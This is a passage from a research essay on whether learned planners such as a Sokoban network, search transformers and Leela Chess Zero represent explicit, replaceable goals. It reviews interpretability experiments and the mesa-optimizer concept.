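Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent, or a box, could take a short or a long route. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activations, marking the short route as unused and the first square of the long one as used. When they edited the agent's path, the network took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. For a box's path, the figure was 56–81%. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the boxes ended up on targets in every success. The edits thus influenced how the network pursued its objective without changing the objective.

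*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* edits the channels directly instead of using probes. Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time. This is again evidence that the plan controls behaviour, but changing one move in a plan doesn't change the plan's goal.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to editing the target. They trained a probe for the next target and then changed the activations it read. On average, this had the intended effect on the agent's action in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several alternatives. For the direction of a box, the figures were 49.3% and 82.5%.

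There are several possible reasons for this failure. The probe was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 54.3 out of 100 compared with 86.4 for box directions. The network may also have no variable for "the next target". In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network plans routes for two boxes to the same target, then reroutes one of the boxes to another target. If boxes are assigned to targets in this way as paths grow, a probe could predict the next target from the plan without finding anything that determines it. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that some of their edits failed because they changed only the current square and left contradictory information at the others. Even a successful edit would only have made the agent choose another of the four existing targets.

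In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, disabling a single entity channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels, which hints that target information matters. The channel responds to targets, but also to boxes and the agent's future positions. The paper mentions the result only in an informal table of channel descriptions and doesn't say how the behaviour changed, so an agent that stopped going to one target and an agent that became confused would both count as changed.

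A clean test would be difficult because the encoder feeds the image into every layer on every pass. If a researcher erased a target from one channel, the encoder would soon supply it again, much as the transformer would copy its target from the prompt again at each new node. The edit would have to cover every place where the image enters, which is close to editing the image itself.

The network extends path segments that researchers write into its activations, so an easier way may be to write the end of a path next to an ordinary floor square and keep rewriting it. If the network extended this path back to a box and pushed the box onto that square, it would have used a target that isn't in the image. Nobody has reported trying this.

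For now, a target's location in this network satisfies the first condition for an explicit goal and probably the second. Several channels track target squares closely, and the kernels show how targets start the backward chains. The third condition, that researchers can replace the target inside the network and get a competent plan for the new one, is untested.

### Where the rule about boxes is kept

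The encoder's formula separates the target from the standing objective. The positions of the red pixels, which mark the targets, are part of *x* and change from level to level. The fact that a red pixel starts a chain of box pushes is part of *A*, which has been fixed since training ended. No change to *x* can instruct the network to keep boxes off the red squares or to collect them in the corners, because the game has no way to express those instructions and the network never needed one.

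To get that behaviour, a researcher would have to change the weights, probably in several places. The encoder kernels start chains at targets, other weights stop a chain once it reaches a target, and still others presumably make the network treat a box on a target differently from one that still needs moving. Reversing only the encoder kernels might produce an agent that avoids targets, but it might just as easily produce one that makes no plans. The FAR.AI researchers have edited weights for another purpose. By scaling up the kernels that update and maintain the network's hidden state, they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. Its paths reached further after the change but still led to targets.

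"Boxes belong on targets" therefore seems to be an implicit goal. Bush and colleagues likewise refer to the network's implicit goal of connecting boxes and targets. It is unusually easy to read for an implicit goal, because a picture of the encoder kernels shows a red patch on the side from which boxes should arrive. But being able to read the rule in the weights doesn't mean the network has a variable that could be set to change the goal.

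The network could still have such a variable. Researchers have not explained 21 of its channels, and one of them could in principle hold a constant that means "put boxes on targets". A probe couldn't find it, since it would never vary. But the network doesn't need such a constant, because its kernels turn red pixels into planned pushes without using anything else.

The weights also don't determine whether the rule is about targets or about red things. In this version of the game, red pixels and targets always coincide, so "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes onto red things" produce the same behaviour in every level. This is the red-doors problem from Hubinger and colleagues, and it remains even though researchers can inspect the detection kernel.

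### The mesa-optimizer claim

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof that some agents are mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both search and an explicitly represented objective, but the evidence for these two requirements differs in strength.

There is good evidence that the network searches, though it took some time to emerge. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no sign of two plans at once, and a probe for a plan's value had failed. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in the same level. The later experiment with two equal routes answers the first objection, since both routes were present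 and the network suppressed one. The network also erases dead ends, so its behavior amounts to proposing routes, rejecting those that fail and choosing among the rest.

The objective is harder to find. The later study argues that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, a measure of how good each action is in each situation. Targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network follows the strongest path. But a path's strength seems to reflect how the network assembled it more than how good the path is.

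To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally chooses short routes because it completes them sooner. The training reward subtracts 0.1 points per move, and the agent usually behaves as if it took this penalty into account, but the path channels contain no count of moves.

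Bush and colleagues observed something similar in their network. In five levels, they removed a wall after planning had begun, which opened a better route for one of the boxes. The network switched to the better route in three levels and kept its old plan in the other two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A system that scored its plans by length would have favored the better route in all five levels.

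The FAR.AI researchers accept that the network's values don't account for plan length. They interpret this as a learned objective that differs harmlessly from the training reward, as the theory of mesa-optimizers predicts can happen. The same facts also fit a network with no scoring function, in which routes grow from both ends and the first to connect shuts out the rest. In that case, "prefers whatever connects first" would describe how the network works, not a goal it has.

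The network has an output that estimates future reward, but it gives the claim little support. Training uses the estimate to improve the network, and during play the network produces it alongside its choice of move, after planning is over. The researchers think the network probably calculates it by counting the active squares in the path channels. The estimate would then depend on the plan, whereas an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense should help determine the plan.

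Much of the disagreement comes from how "mesa-optimizer" is defined. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes one as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, which doesn't require an explicit objective. The network qualifies by that standard, or by the looser one that Ngo and colleagues use, and the evidence for its internal reasoning is about as detailed as any that exists. It arguably also meets the original standard of Hubinger and colleagues, who ask for an objective represented "within the system". That might include the weights, and a kernel with a visible red patch is fairly explicit. But if weights count, it is hard to say which trained networks would fail the test, because every network's weights determine what its behaviour serves.

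The network searches for ways to get boxes onto targets, but researchers have not found an objective in it that they could replace. It therefore falls short if the point of finding a mesa-objective is to overwrite it. Both the 2024 study and its successor seem to recognise this gap, as they express the hope that later research will use the network to work out how to identify a model's goal.

### Backward reasoning finished in advance

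The Sokoban network still builds its backward chains during play, even though the rule that starts them is fixed. It is also possible to do all the backward reasoning beforehand. Chess programs do this with endgame tables, which list every possible position with only a few pieces left on the board. To build one, a program begins with all the positions in which one side is checkmated and works backward through the moves that could have led there. It gives each position *p* a number *d*(*p*), the number of moves by either side until mate:

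- *d*(*p*) = 0 if the losing side is to move and is checkmated;
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the smallest *d* among the positions that can follow, if the winning side is to move;
- *d*(*p*) = 1 + the largest *d* among the positions that can follow, if the losing side is to move and isn't checkmated.

Positions without a forced mate have a value of infinity. A program on the winning side looks up in the table the positions its legal moves lead to and picks the one with the smallest number. It can play perfectly this way without searching backward or representing checkmate as its goal.

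The step-counting heuristic for target 6 in the seven-node tree is a small table of the same type. The goal is easy to decode because it is the node with value 0. But changing the goal takes more than moving the zero. If someone wrote 0 at node 4 and infinity at node 6, node 3 would still have 1 and node 2 would still have infinity, so a planner at node 1 would still go to node 3, toward the old goal. Changing a chess table's goal from checkmate to stalemate would likewise require recomputing nearly all its numbers.

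An endgame table shows that a system can be built by backward chaining without chaining backward when it is used, though the table is not a learned planner. The argument from Pre(*g*) requires something to hold *g* while the chaining happens. Here, that was the program that built the table, which finished running long before the game began. A network that had learned such a table in its weights could behave exactly like a backward planner while containing only the results of the chaining.

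*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) describes a different way to build backward reasoning into a fixed system, in which the goal can vary. It studies relational neural networks that take the current state and a goal as input and return the next action. Relational networks, which include transformers, represent a situation as objects and the relations between them, and can handle any number of objects. The paper examines when a network of limited size can perform regression, or reasoning backward from the goal.

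Their method achieves an action's preconditions one at a time, in a fixed order. For example, if block A is on block B and the goal is to have nothing on B, the rule is:

clear(B) ← on(A, B), clear(A), hand free; then unstack A from B

The robot has to clear A before emptying its hand, because clearing A could mean picking up whatever is on top, which would fill its hand again. It then has to keep A clear while it frees its hand. A rule's width is the number of earlier conditions it has to protect at once, so this rule has a width of 1. Mao and colleagues prove that if rules of width *k* are enough to solve a problem, and the rules meet certain conditions about ordering, the search takes time proportional to about *N*<sup>*k*+1</sup>, where *N* is the number of possible facts. For width 1, doubling the number of facts makes the search take about four times as long.

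In block stacking and the standard delivery problem Logistics, the width doesn't depend on the number of objects. For such problems, Mao and colleagues show how to turn the regression procedure into a network of limited breadth, though it may need more layers as the number of objects grows. The network's structure then contains the regression rules, and the input supplies each goal. Changing clear(B) to clear(A) in the input makes the same layers regress a different goal, which the endgame table cannot do. The objective of achieving whatever fact the input marks as the goal is still fixed.

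Sokoban is one of their examples of a problem that a network of fixed size probably cannot solve in general. The DRC's success is compatible with this, because the DRC only has to handle small grids and still fails on more than half of the hardest levels in its usual test set. It can also spread its planning over several moves. Giving it six extra steps to think before the first move raises its solve rate on those levels from 42.8% to 49.7%.

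The construction shows that a network can perform regression in its layers, and Mao and colleagues report that networks of the size their theory predicts can learn to solve such problems by reinforcement learning. The trained networks may not use regression, however, since a network large enough for the backward procedure might still learn another way to choose the same actions.

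## Forward expansion without a representation of the goal

Unlike a backward planner, a forward planner can start searching without any information about the goal. It eventually needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but a network can do this without an internal variable that represents the goal. The environment can test whether the planner has reached the goal and end the search if it has, or training can build the goal into the planner's heuristic.

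### When the environment runs the goal test

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) studies a transformer that searches a hidden tree. At the start of each episode, the environment generates a tree in which every node has either *k* children or none, and makes one leaf the goal. The transformer begins at the root. At each step it receives only the current node's number and one of three labels: 0 for an internal node, × for a leaf that isn't the goal, and ✓ for the goal. It then moves down to a child or up to the parent. An illegal move, such as repeating an earlier move from the same node, ends the episode without a reward. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, with a reward of 1.

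This transformer explores by moving through the tree instead of working out several steps before it moves, so it isn't quite a learned planner. But it learns standard depth-first search, and the network is simple enough for Yang and colleagues to show exactly what influences each move.

Before each move, the network gives every action a score, and a higher score makes an action more likely. Two attention heads contribute to the scores. One retrieves the moves the network has already made from the current node and lowers their scores. The other retrieves labels that match the current node's label. This second head discourages going up from an internal node and triggers backtracking at a wrong leaf.

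The first theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a set of weights with which the two heads carry out the search. For a tree with two children per node, and with a single constant *q* in place of their two, the label adds these amounts to the scores:

| | Internal node (0) | Wrong leaf (×) | Goal (✓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Down to the left child** | *q*/2 | −*q*/2 | 0 |
| **Down to the right child** | *q*/2 | −*q*/2 | 0 |
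| **Up** | −*q* | *q* | 0 |

The other head subtracts a larger constant, *p*, from the score of a child the network has already tried. Attention weights add up to 1, so if the network has tried both children, each loses only about *p*/2. Suppose *q* is 10 and *p* is 60. When the network first arrives at node 2 of the seven-node tree, each child scores 5 and going up scores −10, so it picks a child at random, say node 4. If node 4 is a wrong leaf, going up from it scores 10 and going down scores −5, so the network returns to node 2. Node 4 now scores 5 − 60 = −55, while node 5 still scores 5. If node 5 is also wrong, both children score 5 − 30 = −25, which is less than −10, and the network goes up to node 1.

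The column for the goal label, ✓, contains only zeros, as do its row and column in the matrix that determines which earlier labels the head retrieves. The goal label therefore never influences an action. Any other numbers in the first column would produce the same search, because the episode ends as soon as the network receives ✓. Yang and colleagues note that other constructions are possible, but their training method, policy gradient, should leave the zeros in place. The weights start at zero, and policy gradient adjusts them according to the rewards that follow each action, but no reward ever follows ✓.

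Suppose the goal is node 5 in one run and node 6 in another, and the network's random choices happen to match. Both runs begin 1, 2, 4, 2, and their activations are identical until the network reaches node 5, so patching activations from one run into the other before that point would change nothing. A probe at the root could predict the goal's location no better than chance. Once the network has tried nodes 4 and 5 without success, a probe could detect that the goal is below node 3, but only from the record of failures, which doesn't distinguish node 6 from node 7.

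The × label depends on the goal because it marks a leaf as the wrong one. But any leaf where the episode continues is a wrong one, so × adds no information beyond the fact that the node is a leaf.

Yang and colleagues prove that the network can learn this search from the final reward alone if it trains on trees of depth 1 and then on trees of depth 2. After training only on depth 1, the network almost always succeeds on trees of that depth, but its success rate on trees of depth *l* is at most on the order of 1/*k*<sup>*l*−1</sup>. It has learned to leave wrong leaves and avoid repeating moves, but not to go up from an internal node whose children have all failed, because the only internal node in a depth-1 tree is the root. In the seven-node tree, such a network would get stuck at node 2 if it went there first, so it would find the goal about half the time.

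Training on depth 2 supplies the missing step. The resulting network finds any goal leaf in any full tree up to a chosen maximum depth with probability arbitrarily close to 1, although the bound on the training time grows exponentially with that depth. The proof assumes a simplified transformer and a large *k*. In simulations with three children per node, Yang and colleagues trained networks on depths 1 and 2 and tested them on random trees of up to depth 4. They report that the results broadly agreed with the theory.

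Because the guarantee covers every leaf, success with new goals is poor evidence that a network represents its goal. If the environment moves ✓ from node 6 to node 4, the same weights will find node 4. But no one can change the goal by altering the network's internals. The network also has no stop action, so if it visited node 4 while the goal was elsewhere, it would keep going.

### A heuristic with no place for the goal

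A planner that chooses between branches before reaching the end of any of them can't leave everything to the environment's goal test. It needs a heuristic. Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, let *s′* be the state that follows, and let *h*(*s*, *g*) be the cost of the cheapest path from *s* to the goal *g*. Then *h*(*g*, *g*) = 0, and for every other state

*h*(*s*, *g*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> [*c*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*s′*, *g*)]

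The best action is the one that achieves this minimum.

Now suppose every training problem has the same goal, *g*<sub>0</sub>. The only values that affect the network's results in training are *h*(*s*, *g*<sub>0</sub>), and these vary only with *s*. The network can therefore learn a function *h*(*s*) that has no argument for the goal, and follow the policy

π(*s*) = argmin<sub>*a*</sub> [*c*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*s′*)]

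Giving the network an input for the goal wouldn't change this. A unit with a weight *w* on the goal and a constant *b* computes *wg*<sub>0</sub> + *b*. If *g*<sub>0</sub> never changes, only the sum matters, so training doesn't teach the network to respond sensibly to a different goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes how to avoid this problem by drawing a goal for each episode and supplying it to the network at every step, so that the network's estimates have to depend on *g*.

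In the seven-node tree, let each move cost 1, and let the planner move back up as well as down, which makes every distance finite. For target 6, the heuristic is:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***h*** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At node 1, the total for moving to node 2 is 1 + 3 = 4 and the total for node 3 is 1 + 1 = 2, so the planner moves to node 3. From there, moving to node 6 has a total of 1, while moving to node 7 or returning to node 1 has a total of 3. The planner reaches node 6 without checking whether any node is node 6. It could also look several moves ahead, add up the costs, and apply *h* only to the last node on each path, but *h* still wouldn't need the goal as an argument.

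Yang and colleagues give a learned example in a second version of their task, where the goal is more likely to be down some branches than others. Suppose it lies to the right with probability 0.7 at every node of the seven-node tree. A search that always tries the right child first reaches the goal in 4.4 moves on average, compared with 6 for choosing at random and 7.6 for trying the left child first. If rewards lose a little of their value with each step, the best policy is to try the children in order of likelihood, which Yang and colleagues call ranked depth-first search.

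Their construction needs a small change to do this. In the column for internal nodes, the children receive a list of priorities instead of equal bonuses, with the most likely branch ranked highest. Training produced similar weights in simulations.

The priorities reflect where goals usually were during training, so some information about the goal has moved from the environment into the weights. The priorities act as a crude heuristic that ranks each right-hand child above its sibling, whatever the current episode's goal. If most goals were on the left instead, the network would still find them, because the environment runs the goal test, but it would take an average of 7.6 moves instead of 4.4. The leaf-avoiding fallback in Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer also ranks moves without using the target.

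### What the planner's choices leave open

A fixed heuristic can also leave the goal unclear. The table of *h* fits both "reach node 6" and "go right, then left", because the network could attach the value 0 either to the label "6" or to node 6's position. Only a change such as swapping the labels of nodes 6 and 7 would distinguish the two.

The same difficulty affects inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions may fit any given behaviour in a fixed environment. One of them rewards everything equally, which makes every behaviour optimal.

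Potential shaping produces less trivial examples. It gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites a 1999 proof that this never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose every move in the tree earns −1 until the agent reaches node 6, and the potential of each node is −*h*. After shaping, a move toward node 6 earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away from it earns −1 − 1 = −2. The original reward favours reaching node 6 quickly and the new one penalizes wrong turns, but the best path under both is 1, 3, 6.

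More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports an experiment with 10 states and 5 actions in which the learning algorithm had full information about the optimal policy and about how actions change the state. The algorithm found the wrong reward function, even though that function led to nearly the right policy. To learn more about the goal, researchers have to change the environment, as in the label swap, or look inside the planner.

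### The chess program and its queen

Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977) describes a chess program that similarly behaves as if it had a goal it does not represent. A programmer complains that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description is useful, since opponents can usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but no part of the program represents that rule. The tendency emerges from processes that do other things.

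Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers how such a tendency could arise. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first, and the queen only if it finds no other move that is aggressive enough. Few moves are very aggressive early in a game, so it would often consider the queen. The order in which it considers pieces would then look like a preference for queen moves, much as the order of search in Yang and colleagues' ranked version reflects where goals usually are.

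The cause could also lie partly outside the program. Its tactics for controlling the centre might be so weak that good opponents could force it to bring its queen out to protect its knights. Cummins says that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal. He compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right", which lead to his house only from a particular starting point and do not contain its location. "Go right, then left" depends on the tree in the same way, and the hidden-tree transformer depends on its environment even more, because the environment determines when the search has succeeded.

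A chess program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that a system can execute such a rule without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The program couldn't use the rule as a premise in its reasoning or check it against evidence. A fixed heuristic is similar, since the planner uses the heuristic's values but has no separate statement of what they are for.

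Cummins also warns that the general rule "deploy the currently highest-rated piece" could make a program construct the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs, even if its code contains no such goal. The same applies to neural networks, so failing to find a goal in a network's weights doesn't show that the network lacks one. Researchers also have to examine its activations on actual problems.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

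In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger chess player. Leela combines a neural network with a tree search, but they studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one Leela would play after the opponent's reply.

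A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues altered a small detail of each position, chosen to matter to Leela but hardly at all to the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

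Information about future moves flows both backward and forward through the move sequence. One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads match how particular pieces move, such as the squares a knight can reach, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the third move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

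Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", which fits both backward chaining and forward search, because a forward search also has to send its results back. A planner that expands from node 1 to node 6 and finds the target there has to use that result to choose node 3 as its first move. A backward chain starts from an end state, and it isn't known how Leela finds the third move. It could follow the consequences of a possible first move, or recognize a checkmating pattern and work out how to reach it. The third move's square matters most in the middle layers and the first move's square in the last ones, which fits either explanation. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise account of the algorithm.

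Later studies have added detail without settling the direction of planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela represents the fifth and seventh moves, though the probes were less accurate for more distant moves. The attention head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and two other heads, L12H17 and L13H3, seem to play a similar role in other types of position. L12H12 matters more when checkmate is near, and L12H17 when it isn't. In puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, disrupting the third move of one often made Leela favour the first move of the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

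Signs of look-ahead also appear in an image generator that *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) trained to draw its next chess move. Probes could predict the opponent's reply and the follow-up move better from the generator's activations than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. Without interventions, though, probes can't show that the generator uses this information.

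None of these studies identifies a replaceable goal in Leela. A chess player could look ahead and still keep its evaluation of positions in a separate component, as the engine Stockfish does. Leela's policy, the part of the network that picks moves, could work without a variable for the aim because the aim was to win in every game it trained on. The policy learned to predict how often a tree search would visit each move, and that search used predictions of who would win, so the aim of winning shaped the training data without being an input to the policy.

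Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found behaviour that is hard to explain if a single objective determines Leela's moves. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final layer chose another, usually a quieter one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, since patching and probing gave results similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

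Leela has a separate output that predicts the result of the game. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move as better than the one after the move Leela chose. The network can therefore estimate quite well who is winning, but its policy does not simply pick the move with the best estimate.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play that becomes stronger in the late layers. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. The training target they calculated for these puzzles put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the preference probably worked well in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it doesn't.

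The statement "Leela prefers to play safe" resembles the remark about the rival program's queen in Dennett's example. It can be used to predict moves, but we don't know how the network represents safety. Unlike in Dennett's example, researchers have found a way to adjust this preference from inside the network. But Leela solved more puzzles after the adjustment, so the change made the network better at pursuing the objective it already had.

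### Recovering the goal from the heuristic

A planner can do well with a fixed heuristic *h* that doesn't represent the goal, even as the state with the lowest value. Researchers could try to find the goal by calculating *h* for every state and looking for the lowest value. This works if *h* accurately measures distance, if they can search all the states, and if only one state has the lowest value. The planner doesn't need these conditions, because it only needs *h* to rank the options it is choosing between. Suppose it can only move down, and *h* is 0 at node 3, 1 at node 2, 5 at node 6 and 9 at node 7. It still goes 1, 3, 6, but the lowest value is now at node 3. The priorities in Yang and colleagues' ranked search are even less informative, since they rank right above left at every node and don't single out any leaf.

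Chess has far too many positions to evaluate them all. A search for the lowest value could easily find a position where the network's estimate is wrong, and even a perfect search would find a huge number of checkmates that someone would have to recognize as one goal. Leela's policy also scores moves instead of positions, so researchers would first have to infer a heuristic from its choices, and many different heuristics would fit them.

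Even if a researcher correctly infers from the heuristic that the goal is node 6, they can't redirect the planner by replacing "node 6" with another node, because the planner never computes the goal and no step in its planning depends on it. Changing the target to node 4 would require changing six of the seven heuristic values, so that nodes 1 to 7 had the values 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4 and 4. As with the chess endgame table, moving only the zero isn't enough. The researcher could compute a new heuristic for node 4, but this would amount to solving the planning problem again outside the network.

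A heuristic becomes more like a replaceable goal as the planner looks further ahead. Suppose the planner starts at node 1, follows every path down to a leaf, and applies *h* only there. Swapping the values of nodes 4 and 6 is then enough to send it to node 4, which has a total of 2 + 0, while the best other leaf has a total of 4. The old values at nodes 2 and 3 no longer matter because the planner doesn't use them. In a neural network, however, the same weights produce the values for many states, so it may be impossible to change two values without changing others.

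## Forward expansion with a goal that can be replaced

A forward planner can use a fixed heuristic if its goal never changes. When the goal changes from one problem to the next, the ranking of moves has to change too, so some part of the planner must connect the two. Several systems with learned parts do this without chaining backward from the goal, so forward planning is compatible with an explicit goal. These systems differ in where the goal enters and in how much else depends on it.

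### One row of scores for each target

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths in a directed graph. The prompt contains only a start node and a target, so the network has to store the graph in its weights, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues listed the edges in the prompt. For the seven-node tree, a training sequence might be 1, 6, 1, 3, 6, which gives the start, the target and then the path.

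A hand-written program could solve this task with two tables. In the adjacency table, *A*(*i*, *k*) is 1 if an edge runs from node *i* to node *k*. In the reachability table, *R*(*t*, *k*) is 1 if some path leads from *k* to the target *t*. At node *i*, the program moves to any node *k* for which both entries are 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can imitate this program as closely as desired if it represents each token with about as many numbers as there are nodes.

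To find out what training produces, they analysed a simplified network whose attention always rests on the target. Its score for moving from node *i* to node *k* is

score(*k*) = *W*<sup>M</sup>(*i*, *k*) + *W*<sup>V</sup>(*t*, *k*)

The current node selects a row of the first matrix, which learns adjacency, and the target selects a row of the second, which learns reachability. Suppose training has given a weight of 0 to every real edge and every reachable pair, and −10 to everything else. At node 1 with target 6, node 3 scores 0 + 0 = 0, while node 2 scores 0 − 10 = −10, so the network moves to node 3. Changing the target to 4 keeps the same row of the first matrix but selects a different row of the second, so node 2 now scores 0 and node 3 scores −10.

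The target's row is a single term in a sum, so the goal is easy to replace. Swapping that row inside the simplified network would have exactly the same effect as changing the target in the prompt. The same swap should roughly work in the full one-layer transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, because nearly all the attention there also went to the target's token. However, they changed targets only through the prompt. A researcher would also have to repeat the swap at each node of the path, as in the transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues.

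The network searches only one step ahead, and the rest of the planning is already stored in the weights. The row for target *t* marks every node that can reach *t*, the same set that backward chaining from *t* would find if run to completion. The network thus resembles a chess program with an endgame table, except that it has one table for each target.

### Targets the network has not learned to reach

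Training fills in these rows only from paths that the network has seen. Wang and colleagues prove this by working out which way training pushes each weight *W*<sup>V</sup>(*t*, *k*):

- If *t* was never a target in training, the weight doesn't change at all.
- If *t* was a target but *k* was never the next node on a path to it, training keeps pushing the weight down.
- If *k* was the next node on some path to *t*, training pushes the weight back up whenever it falls too low.

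Swapping in a target from the first group would therefore give the network a row that training never updated. The second group can cause errors even when the target is familiar. Suppose the training data for the tree contains the one-edge paths from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 6, but never the full path 1, 3, 6. These edges are enough to construct the full path. But node 3 has appeared only as the start of a path to 6, never as a next node on one, so its weight in row 6 is as low as that of node 2. With the numbers used above, nodes 2, 3 and 6 all score −10 at node 1, so the network might take the wrong branch or jump straight to node 6 along an edge that doesn't exist.

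The results of a small experiment with the simplified network matched the proof. Wang and colleagues made three training sets from a 10-node graph. The first contained every one-edge path, the second added 20% of the longer paths, and the third contained every possible path. The networks trained on these sets all learned the same edges, but each learned only the reachability in its own training set.

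They then trained full transformers with one to six layers and one to six heads on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Extra heads made little difference, and extra layers helped slightly at most. In the one-layer networks for the two smallest graphs, connected pairs that had not been seen together had almost the same average weight as unconnected pairs.

To see how this affected planning, they sorted the test problems by how much joining each one required. In problems of degree 0, the start node had appeared partway along a training path to the target. In degree 1, it had not, but one of the nodes it leads to had. Degree 2 problems start one step further away, and all remaining problems count as degree 3 or more. Getting from 1 to 6 in the example above is a degree 2 problem. According to the theory, problems of degree 0 or 1 always have a move that scores well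 on both terms, while problems of higher degree have no such first move.

In most configurations, accuracy was much lower on problems of degree 2 or more than on the easier ones, even in the transformers with six layers and six heads. (The 100-node graph had no test problems of degree 3 or more.) Wang and colleagues report consistent results on Blocksworld, a block-stacking benchmark.

They attribute the failure to the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards matching the frequencies in the training data, so giving weight to a connection absent from that data makes the predictions worse. They suggest scoring whole paths instead, or training on data that covers more of the connections. The limitation may not apply to networks that read the graph from the prompt, since the transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues joined edges that had never appeared together in its training data. But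 the limitation shows that a goal can be easy to replace even when the planner plans well for only some of the replacements.

### Heuristics with the goal as an input

The same requirement applies to a search program that uses a learned heuristic. DeepCubeA, which solves puzzles such as the Rubik's cube, has a fixed heuristic *h*(*s*), a neural network that estimates how many moves remain from state *s*. The hand-written search algorithm A* works forward through the states in order of the number of moves made so far plus that estimate. Every new goal requires a new network, which takes more than a day to train.

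In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal gave the heuristic a second input, a goal *G* expressed as a set of facts. The heuristic then estimates *h*(*s*, *G*), the distance from state *s* to the nearest state that satisfies *G*. For the cube, the network receives the goal as a list of 54 entries, one for each sticker, each naming a colour or marking the sticker as unspecified. A goal that concerns only one face leaves the other 45 stickers unspecified.

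Each training problem began with a random state and a random number of random moves from it. Deleting some of the final state's facts turned that state into a goal. The goal was therefore always reachable, and it could range from a single state to a condition that every state satisfied. The network then learned from the same recursion as a fixed heuristic, with *G* held constant.

The resulting system solved all or nearly all of its test problems within 200 seconds each, including 500 random pairs of start and goal that it had not been retrained for. Agostinelli and colleagues compared it with Fast Downward, a standard hand-written planner. On the usual goals for the Rubik's cube and the 24-tile sliding puzzle, their system solved every problem, while Fast Downward solved at most 1.1%. Both solved every Sokoban problem, but the learned heuristic led to shorter solutions.

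The search is hand-written, so this isn't a fully learned planner, but it does show that training can produce a heuristic that adjusts to a very wide range of new goals. The program checks whether the state it has reached satisfies the user's specification, and the heuristic separately receives *G* as an input, so replacing the goal requires changing it in both places.

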